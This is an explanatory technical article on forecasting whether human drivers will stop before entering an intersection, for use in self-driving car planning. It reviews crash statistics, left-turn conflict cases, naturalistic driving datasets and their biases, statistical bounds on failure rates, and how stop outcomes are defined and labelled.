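# Predicting whether another driver will stop at an intersection: forecasts for self-driving car planning

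## Why a self-driving car must forecast whether another driver will stop

In a self-driving car, software rather than a person chooses the path and speed. At an intersection, the car meets vehicles whose paths cross its own, most of them still driven by people, and the software must predict whether each of these other drivers will stop before entering. One useful form for this prediction is a stop probability, which is the chance, forecast at a given moment, that the other driver will stop before entering the intersection. The car needs this forecast during the other vehicle's approach, from about 100 metres away until it enters the intersection, because by the time the outcome is certain, it is often too late to act on it.

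The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) attributes roughly a quarter of the country's traffic deaths and about half of its traffic injuries each year to intersections. FHWA's *About Intersection Safety* reports that 12,036 of the 42,514 people killed on US roads in 2022 died in crashes involving an intersection, a count that includes crashes at driveways. Of those 12,036 deaths, 4,204 occurred at intersections with traffic signals, and 1,272 of the deaths at signals involved someone running a red light. One table in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* counts vehicles instead of deaths and shows similar proportions. It reports that 30 per cent of the vehicles in fatal crashes, and 55 per cent of those in injury crashes, crashed at an intersection or in connection with one.

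Total deaths have since fallen to 39,254 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), and to an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). If FHWA's 2022 share still held, a little over 10,000 of the 2025 deaths would have involved intersections.

Of the vehicles in single- and two-vehicle crashes in 2023, those turning left made up 8.3 per cent in fatal crashes and 13.9 per cent in injury crashes, according to NHTSA; those turning right made up 1.0 and 3.4 per cent. These figures do not measure the risk per turn, because they leave out turns that ended safely. In the usual left-turn crash, called "left turn across path/opposite direction", one vehicle turns left in front of another coming the other way. A study summarised in the U.S. Department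 of Transportation's *Crash and injury prevention estimates for intersection driver assistance systems* (2020) reconstructed 501 such crashes to estimate how many a driver-assistance system could prevent. Teoh (2023), in *Left-turn crashes and motorcycle safety*, found that another vehicle turning left in front of the rider accounted for 26 per cent of fatal two-vehicle motorcycle crashes from 2017 to 2021, more than any other type.

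Where people drive on the right, a car turning left exposes its passenger side to oncoming traffic, which is part of the reason a self-driving car must forecast whether another driver will stop. Tan, Flannagan and Elliott (2017) gave the severe passenger-side impacts that can result as their reason for working on left turns in *Predicting human-driving behavior to help driverless vehicles drive*, one of a set of University of Michigan studies from 2015 to 2017.

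### Perception, prediction and planning

Driving software traditionally does three jobs in sequence, many times a second. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of surrounding objects, such as a van 45 metres ahead in the oncoming lane, travelling at 9 metres per second with its left indicator off. Prediction uses that list and each object's recent movement to estimate where each one may be over the next several seconds. Planning, done by software called the planner, then chooses a path and speed that let the car make progress without coming too close to any of those future positions.

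Some developers now train a single neural network to turn sensor readings into driving decisions, without a separate module for each task. The car must still account for what other drivers are about to do, even if engineers can't identify which part of the network does this.

The planner needs a forecast because a car takes time to stop or pull away. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 37.5 metres to stop. To stop gently before a conflict, it must therefore start braking about five seconds ahead, and the other driver can do a great deal in that time. A car waiting to turn left might need four seconds to pull away and clear the oncoming lane, while an oncoming vehicle at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres. A vehicle that looks comfortably distant when the turn starts may therefore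 arrive before it ends.

The planner needs a forecast because fixed assumptions about other drivers work badly at intersections. Assuming that everybody keeps their present speed works tolerably on an open road but badly at an intersection, where drivers slow down, stop and pull away. If the planner instead assumed that nobody ever stops, the car would brake for every driver waiting to turn across its lane, and on a busy street it would hardly move.

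### Two situations: case A and case B

Most of what follows concerns two situations. In both, two vehicles approach an intersection from opposite directions, and one must cross the other's lane to turn left.

In case A, the self-driving car is going straight, and an oncoming human driver may turn left across its path. The car must forecast whether the human will stop and wait for it to pass.

In case B, the self-driving car is turning left and a human driver is coming straight towards it. The car must predict whether that driver will stop or will reach the intersection while the car is still crossing.

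The two cases differ in who has right of way, the legal priority to go first where paths cross. A driver turning left must ordinarily yield to oncoming traffic that is close enough to be a danger. In case A, the human is turning left and must yield, so the self-driving car depends on the human doing so. In case B, the self-driving car is turning left and must yield, and the oncoming driver need not stop unless a signal or sign requires it. Most humans will probably wait in case A and keep going in case B. The interesting forecasts in case B are those where the light turns yellow, or the oncoming driver slows to make a turn or decides to let the car through, because these events change that expectation.

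Case B is an unprotected left turn, a left turn across oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. (Where people drive on the left, the equivalent is a right turn.) Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, catalogue 21 driving behaviours in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* and judge that this turn makes the heaviest safety demands. Their specification lets the vehicle start the turn only if the signal permits it, no pedestrian or cyclist is in a crosswalk that the turn would cut through, and the gap in oncoming traffic is large enough. They measure the gap as time to collision, which must exceed a threshold that rises in poor visibility.

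Even that gap rule contains a forecast. In its simplest form, time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, which gives the right arrival time only if the oncoming driver holds that speed. If the oncoming vehicle is 60 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 15 metres per second, the rule gives four seconds. If the driver speeds up at 1.5 metres per second squared to get through the light, the vehicle arrives in about 3.4 seconds. If the driver brakes for the light, the vehicle stops before the crossing point and the self-driving car can turn without hurrying.

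Human drivers face the same problem. *Approach Turn Crashes*, a safety page from the City of Fort Collins, Colorado, tells drivers who have pulled forward to turn left that they may legally wait, through yellow and into red, to make sure oncoming traffic is stopping before they complete the turn (case B). It advises drivers going straight through as the light turns yellow not to trust that the person waiting to turn will wait (case A). In both cases, the city asks drivers to watch what the other person is doing rather than rely on what the rules require that person to do.

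### Intent, manoeuvre and legal duty

That advice depends on distinguishing a driver's intent, manoeuvre and legal duty. Intent is what the driver means to do, the manoeuvre is what the driver does with the vehicle, and legal duty is what the driver ought to do under the traffic rules. Usually the three agree, so treating them as the same does no harm, but it causes problems for the planner when they differ.

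A driver in case A may intend to stop and wait before turning left, but brake late, glance at a pedestrian, and roll over the line into the intersection at walking pace. She meant to stop and was required to yield, but she did not stop. A forecast based on her intent or on the traffic code would have been wrong, even with perfect knowledge of either.

The oncoming driver in case B might see the self-driving car waiting, stop, and wave it across, even though he has priority. His intent and manoeuvre agree, but both depart from what the rules entitle him to do. Software that reasoned only from right of way would forecast that he keeps going, so both cars would wait for each other. The wave is also ambiguous, since he may have meant it for somebody on the pavement.

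The planner has to avoid a vehicle in a particular place at a particular time, so it needs a forecast of the other driver's manoeuvre. The driver's intent and any duty to yield are useful evidence for that forecast. A driver with a duty to yield is presumably more likely to stop than one without, but a forecasting model should not treat the duty as a guarantee.

Shinde and colleagues draw a similar distinction in specifying how the self-driving car itself should behave. They define a manoeuvre as a control action without a goal, such as braking or steering left, and a behaviour as an action with a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. They also distinguish legal compliance from compliance with behavioural norms. Legal compliance covers codified rules on signals, speed limits and right of way, and engineers can largely test it. Behavioural norms include courtesy, predictability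 and a defensive attitude to others, which people expect but the law does not always require, and they are harder to write down. The man who waves the car through is following such a norm. In their account, an unprotected left turn at an intersection without signals depends entirely on negotiation through these norms, so a forecast built only on the legal rules has little basis there.

### Two ways to be wrong

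A forecast of stopping can fail in two ways, and they cost different things.

A false stop is a forecast that the other driver will stop when the driver does not. In case A, the self-driving car continues at 15 metres per second because it has forecast that the human will wait, but the human turns when the car is 30 metres away. If the car takes half a second to detect this and respond, it travels 7.5 metres before braking and must then brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is hard but feasible. If the human turns when the car is 20 metres away, the car must brake at 9 metres per second squared. That is about as much as good tyres can manage on a dry road, and on a wet road the cars collide. In case B, a false stop sends the self-driving car across the lane of a vehicle that is still coming, exposing its own side.

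A missed stop is the opposite error, in which the software forecasts that the driver will keep going but the driver stops. In case B, the self-driving car then waits when it could have gone. This delays it and the people queuing behind it by a few seconds, or by a whole signal cycle if that was the only chance to turn. In case A, the car brakes for a left-turning driver who was going to wait anyway, which is uncomfortable for its passengers and surprises a driver following closely.

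Failing to predict a stop is usually less harmful than wrongly predicting one, but it can still lead to a crash. Cruise and Zoox, two developers of self-driving taxis, both had crashes after wrong forecasts of another driver's movement. In the Zoox crash, in 2025, the software had forecast that a driver would proceed, but the driver stopped. Assuming that nobody will stop would also make a car yield to everyone at every intersection. The delays would make it of little use as transport, and other drivers would have to predict its unexplained braking.

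With forecasts of the same quality, a planner that requires more certainty before relying on a stop will have fewer false stops but more missed stops, so reducing both errors requires better forecasts.

### Why speed helps when signals do not

Drivers give few explicit clues about what they will do. Tan and colleagues observe that the turn signal is the only explicit way to announce a turn, and that people do not use it reliably. Even when a driver correctly signals a left turn, the signal does not show whether the driver will wait before turning, which the planner also needs.

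Speed is a useful cue because a driver cannot stop without changing it, and radar and lidar can measure it from a distance without the driver's cooperation. A self-driving car can also use it to calculate how hard the driver would have to brake. To stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v*, a vehicle must brake at an average of *v*²/2*d*. With 10 metres left, a vehicle at 10 metres per second would need 5 metres per second squared, which few drivers choose if they have planned to stop. At 3 metres per second it would need only 0.45, which is very light braking. This is why Tan and colleagues could use recorded vehicle speed to forecast whether a driver would stop before a left turn.

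High speed close to the line nearly rules out a stop, but a slowing car won't necessarily stop, because a driver turning left without waiting also has to slow down. A speed of 15 metres per second is too fast for a tight corner. Forty metres from the line, a driver who will wait and one who will turn without waiting may be travelling at the same speed and braking equally hard. Their speeds may differ only over the last few car lengths, when the self-driving car in case A has little room left to brake.

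## Collecting records of human driving, and what they leave out

To learn how far from the line drivers who wait start to differ in speed from drivers who turn without waiting, researchers need records of many approaches of both kinds. Most researchers use naturalistic driving data, which are records of people driving on public roads without instructions from an experimenter. The sensors may be in the driver's own car, beside the road, on a drone or on a passing self-driving car, and their position largely determines which parts of an approach researchers can study.

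### Instrumented cars

The Michigan stop forecasts draw on the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems study, which colleagues at the same university had run to test warnings for rear-end collisions, drifting out of lane, unsafe lane changes and taking bends too fast. Starting in April 2009, the researchers lent sixteen Honda Accords of model years 2006 and 2007 to members of the public (Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues, 2010, *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test*). Each person used one as their own car for 40 days, with the warnings off for the first 12 days and on for the remaining 28.

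*Development of a Real-time Prediction Model of Driver Behavior at Intersections* (Tan, Elliott and Flannagan, 2015) sensibly used only the 12 days without warnings, since the warnings changed how people drove. With the system on, drivers left their lanes 7.6 times per 100 miles instead of 14.6, and they signalled more of their lane changes. The 12 days, spread over the year to April 2010, gave 3,795 turns by 108 drivers, including 1,823 left turns. About half of the left turns (894) began on major surface roads, 613 on minor ones and 316 on local streets. In 812 of the left turns, the car stopped somewhere in the last 100 metres before the centre of the intersection.

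Tan and colleagues' forecasts used only speed and distance travelled, but the cars also recorded acceleration, steering angle, satellite position and readings from several radars. Five cameras filmed the driver's face and hands, the road ahead and the view behind on each side. Tan and colleagues report that the cars took a reading every 10 milliseconds, whereas Sayer and colleagues report ten a second for most signals. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 15 centimetres between readings at the faster rate and 1.5 metres at the slower one. At the slower rate, if a car is braking at 3 metres per second squared, the speed reading nearest to a given metre mark could be wrong by at most about 0.15 metres per second, which is too little to overturn the results.

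How the drivers were recruited matters more. Sayer and colleagues drew several thousand licence records at random from eight counties around Ann Arbor and sent postcards, and interested people telephoned. The screening rules, which the report gives as rules for the pilot test, excluded anyone with a recent felony driving conviction, such as one for drunk driving, and anyone who drove much less than the average for their age and sex. Of 117 drivers, the team kept the 108 with the best data. They were split equally between men and women and among three age groups (20 to 30, 40 to 50 and 60 to 70), and each received $200. They drove where and when they liked, but in a borrowed car with a camera pointing at their face.

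### Radar at the roadside

Equipment at the intersection avoids that last problem, because drivers don't know about it. At each of three intersections in south-west Virginia, researchers in the Cooperative Intersection Collision Avoidance System for Violations project (CICAS-V) mounted a radar and a camera on all four arms that carry the traffic lights. *Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data* (Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues, 2011) uses the records from one of these, the Peppers Ferry intersection in Christiansburg. The radars there measured each vehicle's speed and distance 20 times a second from about 150 metres out. Another device sensed the current to the signal lamps, so the record includes the colour of the light throughout each approach.

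Over 93 days the equipment recorded 3,018,456 approaches. Aoude and colleagues wanted to classify drivers as likely or unlikely to run a red light, so they needed examples of both. They counted a violation when a vehicle crossed the stop line after the light turned red and travelled at least 3 metres into the intersection within half a second. They counted drivers as compliant if they stopped before the line on yellow or red. After removing broken and very short tracks, the team selected 1,673 violating and 13,724 compliant approaches.

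That selection leaves out drivers who legally went through on green or yellow, so every driver in it who did not stop broke the law. Violators make up 11 per cent of the selection, compared with 0.06 per cent of the approaches that the radars recorded. A model that used 11 per cent as the true frequency would predict violations about 200 times too often.

Some of the violations were probably not real. Doerzaph and Bhagavathula (2011), in *Identification of Factors Related to Violation Propensity*, had analysts check the CICAS-V records against video. Software had flagged 16,998 possible violations at the three intersections, and the analysts confirmed 8,089. In one common error, the radar registered a trailer as a separate vehicle, which seemed to cross on red after its truck had crossed on yellow. The software also flagged ambulances, funeral processions and vehicles that had stopped just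 over the line. At Peppers Ferry the analysts confirmed only 914 violations. Both teams used the same definition of a violation, so if the video count is complete, at least 759 of the 1,673 violating approaches (45 per cent) were mislabelled.

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute also put recording equipment at six stop-sign approaches in the same part of Virginia. The approach matters there too, but there is no changing light to record.

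### Drones and self-driving fleets

A drone over an intersection films every vehicle in its view, and software turns the video into positions and speeds. A driver turning left and the oncoming vehicle then appear in the same record, so researchers can measure the gap that the driver accepted or refused. For *FLUID*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) filmed signalised intersections and counted 2.8 conflicts between vehicles a minute, involving about 15 per cent of the motor vehicles. They publish the signal states, maps and raw video along with the tracks. The Songdo dataset from South Korea is larger, with about a million vehicle tracks from 20 major intersections (*DRIFT open dataset*, 2025).

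Even so, the event a researcher wants may be rare in the data. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses 132 minutes of drone data from two neighbouring intersections in Florida where drivers may turn left across oncoming traffic. At 30 frames a second, this is about 237,600 frames, of which 819 were usable and showed a left-turning vehicle in conflict with an oncoming one.

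Self-driving cars, and human-driven cars carrying the same sensors, record the surrounding traffic from the viewpoint that a forecasting system will have in use. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual format as a short scene split at a reference moment into a history, which the model receives, and a future, which it must predict.

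The recorded scenes are short for studying whether drivers stop. *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses the Motion dataset published by Waymo, an operator of self-driving taxis. The dataset then held 526,731 clips of 9.1 seconds each. At 10.5 metres per second, the average speed in the Michigan turns, a car takes 9.5 seconds to cover 100 metres, and one that stops takes longer. Many clips must therefore begin after the driver has slowed, or end before anyone can tell whether the driver stopped.

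Li and colleagues extracted over 37,000 encounters with traffic lights and 44,000 with stop signs, all by Waymo's own cars. Studying human drivers would require similar work on the surrounding vehicles, whose paths are also in the clips. Their review of other public datasets shows that coverage of signals is uneven. The nuScenes dataset, from Boston and Singapore, marks where the traffic lights are but not their colour. nuPlan, a later dataset from four cities, includes colours inferred from the way vehicles moved. This is a problem for stop forecasting because, if software labels a light red when the cars in front of it stop, a model that predicts stopping from the colour is partly using the outcome as an input.

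Newer datasets have moved towards difficult situations. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) lists a dataset from the chip-maker NVIDIA and a Waymo challenge for software that drives from camera images, both from 2025. The 2026 datasets include KITScenes Multimodal, the subject of *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), and *nuReasoning* (2026), which concentrates on rare events. KITScenes LongTail, a companion to KITScenes Multimodal, appears in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026). Its makers gathered 1,000 nine-second scenarios over two years, favouring road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. Each scenario comes with an instruction for the car carrying the sensors. The set is meant for testing how well software drives, and it contains few human stops at intersections.

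### A controlled road test

Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel (2026), in *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer*, set up a portable traffic light on a straight, traffic-free road in Germany. Thirty licensed drivers took turns in one Audi A6. Each made twelve main runs at an instructed 40, 50 or 60 kilometres per hour, and some added runs at 70. The light turned yellow when the car was a preset distance away, between 12 and 79 metres. In 392 of the 449 runs, the driver decided whether to stop. In the rest, the researchers told the driver to stop in every case so that they could record hard braking.

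These measurements are much more precise than anything in naturalistic data. Corrected satellite positioning located the car to within centimetres. The team also measured the delay between the command and the lamp lighting up, which could have put the car's recorded position at yellow off by as much as 4.5 metres, and reduced that error to under 30 centimetres. They could therefore compute the deceleration needed to stop at the moment of yellow for every run, and this was the best single predictor of the driver's decision.

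The experiment left out most of the reasons people stop or go. No driver was late for work, following a bus, or turning left in front of an oncoming car. The drivers knew the light would probably change, although the team mixed in a run with a steady green to make it less predictable. The researchers also chose distances at which drivers tend to hesitate. This is an efficient way to find where drivers switch from stopping to going, but the share of stops in the data, 274 of 392, reflects the design and would not hold on a city street.

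The table sets out what each method records about a single approach.

| Method | Source of the driver's speed | Signal colour | Oncoming vehicle | Can researchers recognise the same driver again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumented cars, as used by Tan and colleagues | The driver's own car | Not used | Not used | Yes |
| Roadside radar (CICAS-V) | Radar, from about 150 m | Yes | Yes, within radar range | No |
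| Drone | Video from above | In some sets | Yes, if in the frame | No |
| Self-driving fleet | The passing car's sensors | In some sets | Yes, if in view | No |
| Controlled test by Khoshkdahan and colleagues | Corrected satellite positioning | Yes | None present | Yes |

### Whom and what the records miss

The Michigan data come from 108 volunteers aged 20 to 70 who lived within an hour and a half of Ann Arbor. The screening probably removed some of the drivers a forecaster most needs to know about. At the Virginia intersections, Doerzaph and Bhagavathula found that the odds of a driver going straight through a red light were about 13 times higher around midnight than at ten in the morning, though the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 68). They suspect tiredness or drink, and a study that turns away people with recent drink-driving convictions will contain less drink-driving.

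Red-light violation rates can vary widely even between nearby intersections. The three Virginia intersections lie in one valley, have similar layouts and speed limits, and served many of the same people. Yet the violation rate for drivers going straight or turning left was 29 per 100,000 crossings at Peppers Ferry, 61 at the second intersection and 161 at the third. If rates can differ more than fivefold within one valley, a model trained on Michigan drivers should not be trusted much in Mumbai until someone has tested it there. The large public datasets do not fill this gap. They come mainly from a few cities in the United States and Europe, plus Singapore, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

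The vehicles are an even narrower sample. All the Michigan drivers used the same model of Honda Accord, now about twenty years old. Doerzaph and Bhagavathula found that buses, trucks and vehicles with trailers had three times the odds of running a red light that cars and vans had, perhaps because they take longer to stop and to get going again. An electric car with regenerative braking, which recovers energy through the motor, can slow noticeably when the driver just lifts off the accelerator. Khoshkdahan and colleagues chose a diesel partly to keep that effect out of their data. Today's roads do have electric cars, and a model trained on the old Accords might classify this slowing as the start of a stop.

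When the same drivers appear repeatedly in a dataset, it holds less independent evidence than its size suggests. In the Michigan data one driver made 139 turns and another made 8, with a mean of 35, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that turns by the same person, often on similar roads, are not independent. A driver who turns at the same junction every morning may also know from experience how long the light lasts. The Virginia data have the same weakness. Many of the three million approaches must be by commuters who crossed Peppers Ferry twice a day, but there is no way to tell how many, because the radar gave each approach its own identifier and could not recognize a returning car.

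The data also lack context. A driver may stop before a left turn because the light is red, because the car in front has stopped or because an oncoming vehicle is too close. Only the last is the yielding that matters in case A, where the self-driving car is the oncoming vehicle. A model given only speed cannot distinguish these reasons. Tan and colleagues say that adding the presence of a vehicle ahead, or the point where the driver switched on the turn signal, might improve forecasts made far from the intersection. Part of this gap could be filled by going back through the recordings, since a forward radar and camera were on board. The left-turn data also contain nothing for case B, in which the other driver is coming straight on. The Virginia records suit that case better, since they include drivers going straight who met a changing light.

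A car's own speed reading also differs from an estimate made by outside sensors. Suppose the other driver is 20 metres from the line at 8 metres per second. Stopping at the line requires a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared. If the observing car overestimates the speed by half a metre per second and underestimates the distance by one metre, it calculates 1.9; with the opposite errors it calculates 1.3. It may also lose sight of the vehicle behind a van, which leaves a gap that the vehicle's own speed record would not have. Radar and fleet data come closer to real conditions, but researchers clean them afterwards. Li and colleagues smoothed out implausible accelerations, and the CICAS-V team smoothed its radar tracks. If the smoothing uses later readings to correct earlier ones, the signal is cleaner than any car could have had at the time.

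Older records also contain no self-driving cars. The Michigan drivers were responding to other human drivers, and people may behave differently when they see a car with an empty front seat.

### What a clean record can prove

Violations are rare, and crashes are much rarer. Virginia's transport department counted 55 crashes a year at the three CICAS-V intersections, which together carried 84,551 vehicles a day, or about one crash for every 560,000 vehicles. (Doerzaph and Bhagavathula write one for every 200,000, but their figures do not support it.) At that rate, the project's 5.5 million recorded crossings would include about ten crashes of any kind. The Michigan study had seven crashes that required work on the sensors. The serious one was a rear-end collision on a limited-access road, and most of the others were minor, such as reversing into a post, so they do not help researchers learn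 what precedes a left-turn crash.

A forecaster might still point to a long run of correct forecasts with no failures. The rule of three says how much such a run proves. Let *p* be the true chance of failure in one case. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make a clean run unlikely, so we look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

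(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* cases without a failure, is about 3/*n*.

If a model forecast all 812 Michigan stops correctly, the upper bound on its rate of missed stops would be 3/812, or 0.37 per cent, so the data would still be compatible with one missed stop in every 270. The 1,011 left turns in which the driver did not stop provide the evidence on false stops, and a perfect score there would give an upper bound of 0.30 per cent. A self-driving taxi that meets a few dozen left-turning drivers a day could then wrongly forecast a stop every week or two.

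Repeated stops by the same drivers weaken the bound further, because the rule assumes independent cases. In the extreme case where every driver always did the same thing, the 812 stops would amount to at most 108 independent cases, and the bound would rise to 2.8 per cent. The correct bound is somewhere between this and the original figure, and finding it requires a statistical correction.

The rule also gives the number of cases needed to meet a target. To show that failures happen less than once in a million cases, a developer needs three million cases without one. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Three million stops is about 3,700 times the Michigan total. The radar at Peppers Ferry recorded almost exactly three million approaches in 93 days, which would be just enough if every approach counted as a test and the model never failed. Even then, the result would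 hold only for one intersection in one season, with the same commuters passing through repeatedly. One in a million is a reasonable target given that ordinary crashes there happen about once in 560,000 crossings, although not every wrong forecast leads to a crash.

### Pooling, simulation and targeted collection

Pooling more data would lower this bound, but not to one in a million. The second Strategic Highway Research Program, a much larger American study of people driving their own cars, covers 5.4 million trips and 34.4 million miles, according to *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (2025). The Michigan fleet covered 213,309 miles, perhaps 64,000 of them in the 12 days without warnings. If drivers in the larger study stopped before left turns as often per mile, it would hold about 440,000 such stops, and predicting all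 of them correctly would bound the failure rate at roughly one in 145,000. That is much lower than one in 270, but still about seven times higher than one in a million.

Pooling datasets helps most with the shortage of drivers and places, provided that the datasets differ in those respects. Combining several from the same few cities adds records but little variety. Datasets may also measure distance from different points. Tan and colleagues measured it from the centre of the intersection, whereas the CICAS-V definitions use the stop line, which may be many metres away at a wide junction. Combining the two requires the original tracks, so that everything can be recomputed from one reference point.

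Simulation can produce rare events in any quantity, but computer-generated drivers can only do what their model allows. Three million simulated stops without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, and the rate on the road may be higher if real drivers do things the programmers did not think of. The survey of mixed traffic recommends synthetic data for rare events provided it matches real distributions, which is hard to check for events that hardly anyone has recorded. Real people in a driving simulator make human decisions, but, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues object, they don't feel the braking. Simulation is more convincing for sensor errors, because engineers can measure a radar's typical error, add errors of that size to clean speed records and see how much worse the forecasts get.

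Targeted collection means recording where interesting cases are likely to occur, or selecting them from a large record. Doerzaph and Bhagavathula matched 3,000 violations with 3,000 compliant approaches in which the light had turned yellow when the vehicle was a similar time from the intersection. This left 6,000 approaches to study in detail instead of 5.5 million. Targeted collection is probably the best use of a limited budget, but the resulting sample doesn't show how often violations naturally occur, as with the MIT selection, in which 11 per cent were violators. The Virginia researchers can recover the natural frequencies because they know how many vehicles passed in total. For a set such as KITScenes LongTail, whose scenarios were chosen for their difficulty, this isn't possible unless the ordinary driving left out was also counted.

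Near-misses and violations are common enough to study, so some researchers count them instead of crashes. In Virginia, vehicles going straight or turning left ran red lights about twice as often at the second intersection as at Peppers Ferry, but the second intersection had about half as many crashes per vehicle. Doerzaph and Bhagavathula had expected the two rates to rise and fall together and could not explain why they did not. A model that is better at forecasting violations may therefore be no better at forecasting the ones that end in a crash.

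Driving records become outdated, and the only remedy is to collect new ones. The survey recommends continuing collection over years, since people's behaviour may change as they get used to sharing the road with self-driving cars.

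## Defining a stop and choosing the measurements that predict it

Recordings of drivers approaching an intersection contain only speeds and positions, so before researchers can fit a model, they have to decide which approaches count as stops and which measurements might forecast them. Tan and colleagues explained these choices step by step in their 2015 paper on the Michigan drivers and reported several alternatives that gave worse forecasts.

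### From seconds to metres

The Michigan cars recorded speed over time, which makes one approach hard to compare with another. If two recordings start 100 metres from the centre of an intersection, with one car travelling at a steady 15 metres per second and the other at 8, then five seconds later the faster car is 25 metres from the centre and the slower one is 60 metres away. The same moment in the two recordings therefore describes different parts of the approach. The mismatch grows if a car waits half a minute for a gap. Aligning the recordings by the moment each car reached the centre would produce a model that a self-driving car could not use, because it has no way to tell in advance when the other driver will get there.

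Tan and colleagues instead converted each recording into a distance series, the car's speed at every metre from 100 metres to 1 metre before the centre. At each metre mark they used the speed reading taken closest to it, or the average if several were equally close. They chose this over fitting a line or a smooth curve through the readings, judging that it added an error of at most 0.01 to 0.02 metres per second. That figure applies to a reading every 10 milliseconds; with a reading every 100 milliseconds, the error would be larger but still small.

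The conversion discards the time a car spends standing still. A car that waits 40 seconds at the line and one that pauses for a second can have identical distance series, because waiting adds no distance. A model trained on these series can forecast that a driver will stop, but not when the driver will set off again. This matters in case A, where the self-driving car needs the left-turning driver to stay stopped until the self-driving car has passed.

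Measuring from the centre of the intersection also affects the data, because a driver who means to stop usually aims for the stop line, and its distance from the centre varies. Suppose a car is 30 metres from the centre, travelling at 12 metres per second. If the stop line is 10 metres before the centre, the driver must brake at 3.6 metres per second squared to stop there. At a wider junction, with the line 18 metres before the centre, the driver must brake at 6 metres per second squared. Of two drivers recorded at the same speed and distance from the centre, one may therefore be able to stop in reasonable comfort while the other would have to brake very hard. The Michigan turns started on roads ranging from local streets to major roads, so the data probably contain both situations.

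### What counts as a stop

Tan and colleagues counted a vehicle as stopped when its speed was at most 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace. A threshold of zero would miss the many drivers who almost stop but keep rolling slightly. Any threshold above zero is somewhat arbitrary, since a driver creeping forward at 0.9 metres per second counts as stopped but one at 1.1 does not.

The definition counts a stop anywhere between 100 metres and 1 metre from the centre. A driver who halts in a queue 80 metres back counts as having stopped, and so does one who rolls over the line and waits inside the junction for a gap. This is broader than what a self-driving car's planner has to forecast, which is whether the other driver will stop before entering the intersection. The difference may be harmless in case A, because a driver waiting just inside the junction can still be clear of the oncoming lane,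 but it would not be harmless for a pedestrian on the crosswalk.

Applying the threshold to the converted speeds can also miss a few real stops. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops halfway between two metre marks passes the first mark at 1.4 metres per second. If it accelerates away at the same rate, it also passes the second mark at 1.4, so neither speed is below the threshold. This is probably uncommon, because most drivers ease off the brake in the last metre, but applying the threshold to the original readings would avoid it.

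Researchers with other aims define the event differently. In *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used 3,314 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at 18 Minnesota intersections without signals, which one trained annotator had labelled from video. They counted a driver as yielding if the driver either stopped or changed speed to let the pedestrian cross. This definition suits pedestrians, who need only enough time to cross, but a model trained on these labels would predict yielding, which may not involve a stop.

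Requiring the car to stop behind the line can be too strict. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes 119 runs in which Autoware.Universe, an open-source package of self-driving software, approached a traffic light. The software stopped in 98 of them, always between 0.37 and 1.61 metres past the line, so a strict definition would have counted all 98 as failures to stop. The assessors rated an overshoot of up to 1.2 metres as normal, and 73 of the stops were within that limit.

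### An outcome that changes along the approach

Tan and colleagues labelled each turn at every metre by whether the driver would stop after that point, because this is what a self-driving car needs to predict at each moment. They used this distance-varying outcome instead of the more obvious single label for each turn, "stopped" or "did not stop".

The outcome depends on *c*, the last metre mark at which the car's speed was at most 1 metre per second. It is 1, meaning that a stop still lies ahead, at every mark from 100 metres down to *c*, and 0 at every mark after *c*. If the speed never falls to 1 metre per second, the outcome is 0 throughout.

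In their example, a left turn listed as Driver 40, Trip 34, Turn 1, the car's speed was last at or below 1 metre per second when it was 19 metres from the centre. The outcome is therefore 1 from 100 metres to 19 metres, and 0 from 18 metres to 1 metre.

With a single label, this turn would count as a stop all the way to the centre, even though ten metres out the driver has finished waiting and is accelerating into the junction. A good model would give a low stop probability there, and that correct forecast would be scored as an error. Training on the label would do more harm, because the model would learn that cars accelerating towards the centre often "stop". In case A, this mistake is dangerous because such a car may be about to cross the self-driving car's lane.

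A driver may also stop more than once. If the car halts in a queue at 60 metres, moves up and halts again at 19, the outcome remains 1 until 19 metres because a stop still lies ahead. If the driver goes through without a second halt, the outcome drops to 0 at 59 metres. Tan and colleagues' later paper, which adds a personal tendency to stop for each driver, also gives the model the number of stops the car has made so far. The car's recent speeds no longer include those stops once it has moved on.

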